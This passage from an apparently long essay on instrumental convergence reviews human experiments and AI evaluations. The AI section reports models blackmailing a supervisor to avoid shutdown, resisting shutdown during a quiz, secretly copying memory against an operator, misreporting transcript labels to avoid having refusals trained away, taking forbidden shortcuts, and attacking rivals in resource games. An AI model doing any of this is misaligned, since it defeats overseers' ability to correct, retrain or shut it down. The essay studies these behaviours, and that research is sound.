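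The experiments disagree partly because they let people buy different things. Gidseg's subjects couldn't buy freedom from their partners, because their partners had no way of affecting them. Neither could the people in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study. Those two experiments show that some people will buy influence when they can buy nothing else, which is compatible with Lammers and colleagues' finding that people mostly want power for the freedom it brings. The conflicting findings about interference are harder to reconcile. People may dislike interference mainly because it usually spoils their plans. If so, the wish for freedom is more instrumental than Neri and Rommeswinkel's estimate suggests.

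The economists' experiments also can't show how strongly the usefulness of power motivates people, which limits their relevance to instrumental convergence. They are designed to set usefulness aside and measure what remains. Gomez-Martinez and Herz regard the instrumental value of power as undisputed, and acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of the two motives. Someone who pays 8% for useless power might pay far more if she could use it.

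### Striking first out of fear

Fearon's gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, removed this temptation. Two players each have a red button and can either press it or do nothing. Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a blog article about the experiment, gives the payoffs:

- If neither player presses, both finish with 1,500 points, the highest possible score.
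- A player who presses pays 100 points. The other player loses 1,000 and can no longer press.

An attacker finishes with at most 1,400 points, so greed can't explain the attack. The remaining explanations are spite, where a player gives up a little to hurt someone else a lot, and fear that the other player will press first.

Simunovic and colleagues found that a significant proportion of people attacked when the other player could attack them, even though neither had anything to gain. Attacks were no more or less common when the players belonged to different groups, which were "minimal groups", with no history or real differences behind them. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 participants and again found that people attacked out of fear but not out of spite.

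In the thesis *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls staying passive clearly the better choice because it brings the highest payoff. That is true for two players who trust each other. But a player who is sure she can press her button first gives up only 100 points by pressing and avoids a possible loss of 1,000, so she does better to press if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. (If both players race to press first and each is equally likely to win, the figure is about 18%.) Once a significant proportion of people attack, a purely selfish player may be right to attack as well, and each player who attacks out of fear gives the others more reason to be afraid.

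The effect depends on the setting. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) ran three experiments with groups. In the first, people who faced a possible attack felt intense fear but didn't attack more often. In the other two, the groups had features of real ones, such as punishment or a leader, and people who faced a threat tended to strike first. None of these rates is a sound basis for estimating how often real rivals strike first, because the players lose points rather than their lives and can't negotiate for a month before deciding.

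Still, the game shows that conflict requires much less than the usual story about AI assumes. The players aren't competing for a prize, and each would be happiest if nothing happened. A company and an AI system could be in the same position if each could disable the other, even if the system's goals required nothing that people needed. Their shared goal of self-preservation would be enough to make them dangerous to each other, as in the security dilemma.

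### States that seek power and leave their neighbours standing

Realists in international relations apply similar reasoning to states. A threatened state has no world police force to call, and it cannot be certain what its neighbours intend. The realist John Mearsheimer concludes that great powers try to gain as much power as they can because it is the surest way to survive. Kenneth Waltz, another realist, thought that states mainly want security and that too much power can endanger it by frightening others into joining forces against them. Both treat power as an instrumental goal, but they disagree about how much of it a sensible state would want.

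The decades since 1945 partly support each of them. States have continued to build armies, form alliances and compete for influence. But they have seldom taken over entire countries, as Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union did in the ten years before 1945. Some states have still seized territory by force. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Conquest is still possible, but most strong states have not tried to annex their weak neighbours.

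Mearsheimer could answer that he would expect this from states that calculate, because a state that wants power has no reason to start a war that would leave it weaker. Iraq started such a war when it invaded Kuwait, and a coalition forced it out. Others would credit the United Nations Charter, which forbids taking territory by force, or trade, which can make a neighbour more valuable as a customer than as a province. Nuclear weapons, which appeared in the same year as the Charter, may also have played a part. These changes came too close together for the record to show how much each contributed. It does show that agents can want power for decades, and have the means to take it, without trying to take everything.

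"AI Survival Stories", a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out the ways humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. One is that people succeed in giving AI systems human values, which the paper considers less likely because of instrumental convergence. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replies that nation-states often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. A state can also want power without wanting it enough to wipe out its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

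Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points. They answer that peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in strength. People might be unable to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which states are not very reassuring either. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a war that wiped out humanity would add up to about a 39% chance within 5,000 years.

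Deterrence explains much of why states don't conquer each other, but not all of it. Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s and has not been conquered, although it couldn't defeat a determined neighbour on its own. This is partly because other states would object. A weak country can be safe when several strong ones don't want a rival to take it. AI systems might protect people in a similar way, but only if at least some of them cared what happened to people or gained something from protecting them.

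Svarc's other point, about how strongly an agent wants power, is much the same as Thorstad's objection about catastrophic goal pursuit. Cappelen and colleagues accept that instrumental convergence alone may not lead to extinction. They suggest the danger would be greater if people treated AI systems very badly, for example by constantly destroying and replacing them and taking everything they produced. Estimating this risk would mean multiplying the chance that a system seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. With invented values of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 3%. They say their argument requires only that the chance of successful alignment fall by a few percentage points. This claim is much more modest than Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome, and the example of nation-states doesn't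 refute it.

### Where people are a poor guide

People have many goals, and they get enough of most things fairly quickly. *It's All About Control*, an Association for Psychological Science press release on work by M. Ena Inesi and her colleagues, reports that people who lack power want more choice, and that those with plenty of choice don't strive as hard for power. This fits Lammers and colleagues' finding that autonomy satisfies the desire for power. A person who has control over her own life usually has children, friends or a garden to attend to, whereas an agent like Bostrom's paperclip counter has only its count, and can never be certain enough of it. Human moderation is therefore poor evidence about an agent with a single goal that it can always pursue a little further, but better evidence about a system with a mixture of goals that it can each satisfy easily.

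Valuing power for its own sake could lead people to seek it more than machines would. If LeCun and Zador are right, an AI system might lack this motive, which led 41% of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants to pay for a useless choice. But a system trained on human writing learns from many descriptions of people who have the motive, and it could pick up some of it without having evolved.

People are also similar in strength. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, and a dictator still has to sleep and rely on guards. No human has been able to copy himself or do without other people's work. Dictators who wanted to control the world had to share power with the people who carried out their orders, and those people could refuse. The dictators' failure is evidence of the limits of human ability, but much weaker evidence of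 how a person with the abilities of Bostrom's singleton would behave.

The human cases that come closest to a large gap in strength went badly for the weaker side. When European settlers arrived in Australia and the Americas, many of the peoples already living there lost most of their land, and violence and disease killed a great many of them. A settler didn't need to hate these people to want their land for sheep or wheat. Many settlers belonged to churches that condemned theft and murder, and some objected, but not enough to stop it.

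Norms restrain people in ordinary life, and not only through fear of the police. Most people grow up among others who reward honesty and punish cheating, and they come to care about honesty themselves. AI developers try to produce a similar result by training a system that may have no childhood, body or need for company. Well-behaved people are therefore evidence that an intelligent agent can have scruples strong enough to outweigh the usefulness of power, but not that a particular training method will produce them.

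## Tests of AI models that face shutdown or replacement

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which language models handled the email of fictional companies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the best-known result. Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time, could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

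Anthropic called this kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment" and found it in other companies' models too. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. This was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a model instructed to serve American interests reasoned that decommissioning "would permanently end that capability". Russell's coffee robot would reason the same way, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. But the company's plans threatened both the model's goal and its continued operation, so either could have been its motive.

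To separate the effect of threatened replacement from that of goal conflict, Anthropic ran a version of the test with no goal conflict. The model had no explicit goal, and according to the emails, its replacement had exactly the same aims and performed better. Most models still blackmailed the executive, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by a reader in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

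The coffee robot would not resist shutdown if a second robot were ready to finish the errand. Some models doubted that their replacement shared their aims, which would give them a reason to resist. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or made up ethical rules that permitted it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

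### Four explanations and how to test them

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for results like these. Each predicts that a different change to the test will affect what the model does.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists because resisting helps with its goal | Make resistance useless, or let the model finish its task first | Resistance stops |
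| The model imitates AI characters from stories in its training text | Train it on stories about well-behaved AI systems | Resistance falls, though it would be just as useful |
| The model doesn't know which instruction comes first | State the order of priority plainly | Resistance falls |
| The model suspects a test | Make the test harder to recognise, or suppress the suspicion | Behaviour changes, in either direction |

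More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and a single change in its behavior can fit two of them. For example, if a model stops resisting shutdown when clearly ordered to accept it, it may have been confused before, or it may have understood and now have a stronger reason to comply.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

The dispute about instructions began with an experiment by Palisade Research. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, they were told that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

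According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

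Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned that shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that accepting shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| Told the same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
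| No advance warning, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% failure rate overstates resistance to shutdown, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, including looking around first or trying to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Palisade's own clarified instructions had not fully removed the behaviour, and when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test, it worked less well than their own.

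They concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. A reader objected that the models were doing what instrumental convergence predicts, trying to stay on because being switched off would have stopped them from finishing the quiz. A clear order changed what they did because they gave even more weight to following instructions, but that doesn't rule out the original reasoning.

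The last row of the table shows that the models accepted shutdown every time once they had finished the quiz. At least in this setting, that is strong evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, but it is what we would expect from a model that wanted to stay on only to finish its task.

One of the study's authors replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the user's instructions, the developer can add instructions that limit how it pursues the goal, but a model with a lasting goal of its own might ignore them. The reader thought this made little difference to the overall risk, because each new task gives the model a fresh reason to keep running, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that clearer instructions are not a general solution.

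Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown in Palisade's test, that the test used a single kind of task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4. OpenAI and xAI have since replaced the three models that resisted most.

### Asking newer models to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026 by inserting a request to stop into recordings of programming work. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks and 50 conversations with real developers. Each model faced six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their real operator.

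The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file that the model had to read. In the tests with a fake request, the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

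| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

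Fable 5, an Anthropic model, carried on in nearly a quarter of the tests without a signature check and in none of those with one. It also ignored almost all the fake requests. Its refusals therefore look much more like caution about unverified requests than a preference for staying on. A test can't distinguish the two if the model has no way to check who is asking.

Unfinished tasks did contribute to some refusals. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end. Across all the models, claims that the work was almost done also became more common towards the end.

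In the developer conversations, 61% of the refusals came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. However, some of the refusals were misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the developer-conversation refusals that Biyani and colleagues classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing shutdown.

These rates are much lower than Palisade's, but the tests measure different things. Grok 4.6 could refuse to stop, but it had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, so its 0.4% rate does not show that it would accept shutdown in Palisade's quiz. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated people into never asking it to stop.

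A simulated case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows why counting refusals isn't enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began shutting it down, it copied its memory, and when he asked it to remove the copy, it secretly made another. Lynch and colleagues were searching for bad behaviour, so the case shows that this behaviour is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

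### Changing whether a shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied how useful a forbidden action would be while keeping everything else much the same, which neither the quiz nor the stop requests did. It tested ten models on seven tasks that a remote office assistant might have. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a control that would shut down the model's machine. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

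Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help with the task? | Does the official procedure work? | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.9% |
| No | Yes | No | 17.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% |

When the shortcut was allowed, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped and almost never if it didn't. Both versions allowed the shortcut, so the difference is good evidence that usefulness influenced the choice. When the shortcut was forbidden, the rate stayed low except when the shortcut was the only way to finish. Telling the models that success was critical or that their own existence was at stake made no difference.

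In most of the cases that the researchers reviewed, the model tried the official procedure first. This fits a system that tries to finish its task and sometimes breaks a rule when it gets stuck, not one that seeks power whenever it can. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they say some of the shortcuts are not standard examples of instrumental convergence.

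The models also responded to instructions. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

### Successors and future training

Models appear to favor self-preservation much more when researchers ask for their opinion. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models judge whether a company should upgrade its software. Each model judged the same upgrade twice, once as the system that would be replaced and once as the proposed replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, most models based their judgment on their role rather than the merits of the upgrade more than 40% of the time. As the existing system, they made up switching costs that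 they dismissed when they were the proposed replacement.

The bias shrank when the scenario presented the successor as a continuation of the model, as one would expect if models wanted to stay in place only so that their goals would survive. But a model told that it is the existing system may also argue for that system because it takes this to be its role. The 40% figure is evidence of biased judgement, but it does not measure how often models would act to prevent an upgrade.

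Lynch and colleagues came closer to testing goal preservation. They showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to help either run an experiment that would distress AI systems or maintain a surveillance system, and asked them whether Claude had complied. The correct answer was no, but the instructions said that transcripts given this answer would be used to train future models not to refuse.

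Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74% of 90 trials when the instructions said that the correct answer would train away refusals, but in only 3% when they said that the wrong answer would. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the expected effect on training must have influenced its answers. In some trials, it wrote that an honest label would change "future versions of me".

This looks like goal preservation. It could also be concern for the people under surveillance, since Opus 4.8 did not always describe the effect as a change to itself. A more precise definition of compliance raised its share of correct answers to 92%. Models from other companies were wrong in at most 14% of trials under the original wording. They may have cared less about these cases, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important.

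### Stories about AI, and what training changed

Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, concluded that the original blackmail was mainly caused by a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. The training had taught the model how to answer people but not how to behave when it could act on its own. In a dramatic scenario, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

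Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter version of the report, describes a test of the idea of a training gap. A smaller model was given a scaled-down version of the safety training, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.

Some evidence also supports the story explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

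Blackmail would have been just as useful to the retrained model, so usefulness alone can't explain the original rate. However, the stories also described the characters' reasons for behaving well, so the model may have found a better character to imitate, or it may have acquired scruples that outweighed the benefit of blackmail. Repeating the experiment with stories that show the good behaviour but leave out the reasons would help to distinguish these explanations.

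Another of their experiments suggests that models behave better when their training includes reasons for good behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also discussed why the action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of examples. Teaching reasons is closer to Omohundro's remedy for the chess robot, which was to make it care about other people, than to a list of prohibitions.

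The 96% blackmail rate from 2025 no longer describes Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero. The Opus 4.5 result is better evidence because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios. In situations unlike that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Neither result shows how other companies' models would do on the blackmail test now.

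Earlier evidence had suggested that training could make the problem worse. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires. Models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. In 2025, He, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals.

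Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe InstrumentalEval as narrow and say it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A difference in results between two kinds of model is therefore limited evidence that their tendencies differ, because a more capable model might just be better at finding ways to reach a goal.

Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that it matters what the training rewards. In their experiments, reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour continued to improve models first trained on the documents about Claude's principles. They do not claim that this would hold if other training tasks rewarded cheating. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning itself, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with and without it.

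### Models that suspect a test

A blackmail rate of 0% is less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent awareness of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, but even with those patterns suppressed it blackmailed far less often than Claude Opus 4 had.

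A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a shutdown notice is part of a test. In the Google DeepMind quiz, Gemini 2.5 Pro wondered whether the notice was part of the challenge in a third of its failures. Among failures that came after a clear warning to comply, the share was 89%. One author compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to take the key and keep playing.

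Researchers can't settle from a model's written reasoning whether suspecting a test makes it more or less likely to misbehave. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, a difference too small to mean much. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

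Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests look more like real work. They had two other models estimate the chance that each transcript came from a test. The developer conversations averaged 0.79 after the shutdown request, while the benchmark tasks scored 0.95 or more. Real transcripts from ordinary use averaged 0.81, so by this measure the developer conversations looked no more artificial than real ones. The refusal rate in the developer conversations was 1.4%, between the rates on the two benchmarks. This gives no sign that models resist more when a test is harder to recognise, but the tasks and scoring rules also differed.

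A better comparison would combine the methods by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and then offering it a forbidden shortcut, which would help with its task in one version but not in another. If suppressing this awareness made the model take the shortcut more often only when it was useful, that would suggest that the awareness had been holding back means-end reasoning. If the model also took the useless shortcut more often, imitation or confusion would be a better explanation.

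## Experiments in which AI agents share scarce resources

In most of the shutdown tests, the model dealt with people who followed a script and didn't compete with it for anything. To study rivalry, researchers put several AI agents in a small world with a limited supply of resources and count how often one agent takes from another or disables it. They then change the supply to see how the count changes.

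### Apples and a beam

In the best-known early experiment, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to play a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). An agent earned 1 point for each apple it picked up, and the apple grew back after a fixed delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice left the game for a set time. Neither agent gained or lost points for a hit.

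The agents began by moving at random and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back more slowly or a hit player stayed out longer.

Firing needed no reward of its own, because temporarily removing a rival could get an agent more apples. Suppose one apple appears every 10 steps and the players normally get half each. An agent that spends 10 steps aiming loses half an apple. If its rival then stays out for 50 steps, the agent picks up 5 apples instead of 2.5, for a net gain of 2. If the rival is back after 5 steps, the agent picks up only an extra quarter of an apple, less than it lost while aiming. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them up, removing the rival gains nothing.

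In Harris and Suo's simulations, being able to trap the other agent was valuable. The agents in Gathering went further and learned to attack. They also had a defensive reason to attack. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones, most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

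Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. The larger networks helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more difficult, whether that was attacking or cooperating.

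Like the agents in Harris and Suo's simulations, these agents could not make offers or threats, so their fights don't show how rivals who could bargain would behave.

### Four households and one battery

Language models can talk and are trained on text about overfishing, so they might show restraint without millions of practice rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four copies of the same model, each managing one household's electricity. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and can cover 7.25 kWh from its own daytime surplus. It can take the rest from a shared reserve, cut back on flexible uses, or buy from the grid as a last resort.

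The reserve held 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it renewed fastest. Each model's task was to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to protect it. The models couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

The households together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how quickly the reserve renewed, and ran each version ten times with each model. The table shows the average shortfall below half full over 24 days.

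| Most the reserve could regain in a day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The models left the reserve well stocked as long as its renewal could keep up with demand, and ran it down once it couldn't. When renewal was slowest, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. More than 93% of the emergency grid power was used in the second half of the run, so the consequences of what the models took early on mostly came later.

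They could have avoided this with a small cut in use. The gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh is less than half a kWh per household per night, ignoring losses and wear. But the longer they wait, the larger the cut must be, because a reserve that has fallen to a quarter full regains only about 6.9 kWh a day.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues estimated what four purely self-interested households would do if they planned ahead. If they valued each day's service at 95% of the previous day's, they would preserve the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. At 90%, they would run it down about as far as the models did. The models behaved like impatient planners, but the experiment can't show whether they were impatient, misunderstood how the reserve renewed, or failed to coordinate.

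Agents that fail to preserve a shared reserve compete without fighting. This is almost the reverse of the usual story about power-seeking AI, since an agent that wanted to keep its options open would look after the reserve. In Gathering, apples grow back however many the agents take, so patience gives agents no reason to hold back. Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Whether foresight protects others therefore depends on whether an agent needs to preserve the resource or the other agent.

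### What talking changes

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, an earlier test in which five agents, unlike the households, can discuss their problem. They share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. From a full lake, each agent can safely take 10 tons a month.

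Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two similar problems, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, with its groups lasting the full 12 months in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus. Most models never lasted the year, and several exhausted the supply in the first month.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the safe level. The agreements weren't binding, but everyone could see who had broken them.

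A single selfish member made these agreements much less secure. Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents together for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

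Some of the failures seem to come from bad arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how much each agent could take before the stock would shrink. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The sentence prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gave them the result of the calculation, so the improvement can't be credited to moral reasoning alone.

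Agents can also use communication to deceive each other. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies language-model agents in a game where they can attack each other. Allowing them to lie mainly led to more bluffing and more cases where an agent announced one target and attacked another. Agents almost never promised peace and then attacked. They did this even less when they could remember each other's reputations, but they lied just as often overall.

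Punishment is another way to enforce an agreement. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents choose whom to punish in a similar shared-resource game. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit, while groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents typically lasted about 30 rounds. Because this result compares models, it doesn't show how much punishment helped.

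### Voting on who has to leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the fishing agents write laws as short computer programs, preview what each law would do, and pass it by majority vote. A law could cap catches, fine overfishing, move savings from one agent to another, or expel a member.

The five agents each need 7 fish a round, for a total of 35. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings is permanently eliminated. In the easiest version, the lake can yield 50 fish a round indefinitely. In the hardest, the lake shrinks until it can yield only 28 a round, which is enough for four agents.

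Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled some members. When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the hardest version, the rate rose only from 0% to 2.5%, or one run in 40.

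Across all versions, 16.9% of the agents' proposals would have removed a member named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Many proposals were also far too drastic. In the hardest version, 91 of 118 would have expelled two or more members at once. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and produced the only success.

Rehm then took a law from one run that would remove an agent, and varied when the removal would happen. If it happened at once, the preview named the agent who would go, and 8% of voters approved. If it would happen only in some future crisis, the preview showed nobody leaving, and 55% approved. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most of them knew what they were voting for. A safety test could therefore find AI agents unwilling to harm a named colleague and miss their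 willingness to pass a rule that will harm one later.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Under the worst scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The self-interest note also raised support for removing another agent by 13 percentage points on average. Telling voters that the other agent would not survive lowered support by 10 points, while telling them that removal required a documented offence and a warning lowered it by 28.

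These figures give little evidence of a stable wish to survive. When nobody told them what to value, agents running on seven of the eight models favoured themselves over others. But a single sentence could almost reverse that preference, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the same model would do under a different prompt.

Two changes to the hardest version each raised the success rate to 27.5%. In one, Rehm gave the group a stock of 100 units to share out. Proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. In the other, the models reasoned for longer before acting. This made them better at deciding whom to expel, and all 11 successful groups expelled somebody.

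### When the menu includes killing

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) place language model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The agents use up energy as they move or wait, and die when they run out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

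The instructions describe these rules without giving the agent a goal. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), however, the instructions tell the agent that its primary goal is to survive, so an agent that attacks may only be doing what it was told.

In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. Waiting used up one unit per step. The table shows the proportion of trials in which an agent attacked or shared energy, and the effect of adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

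| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

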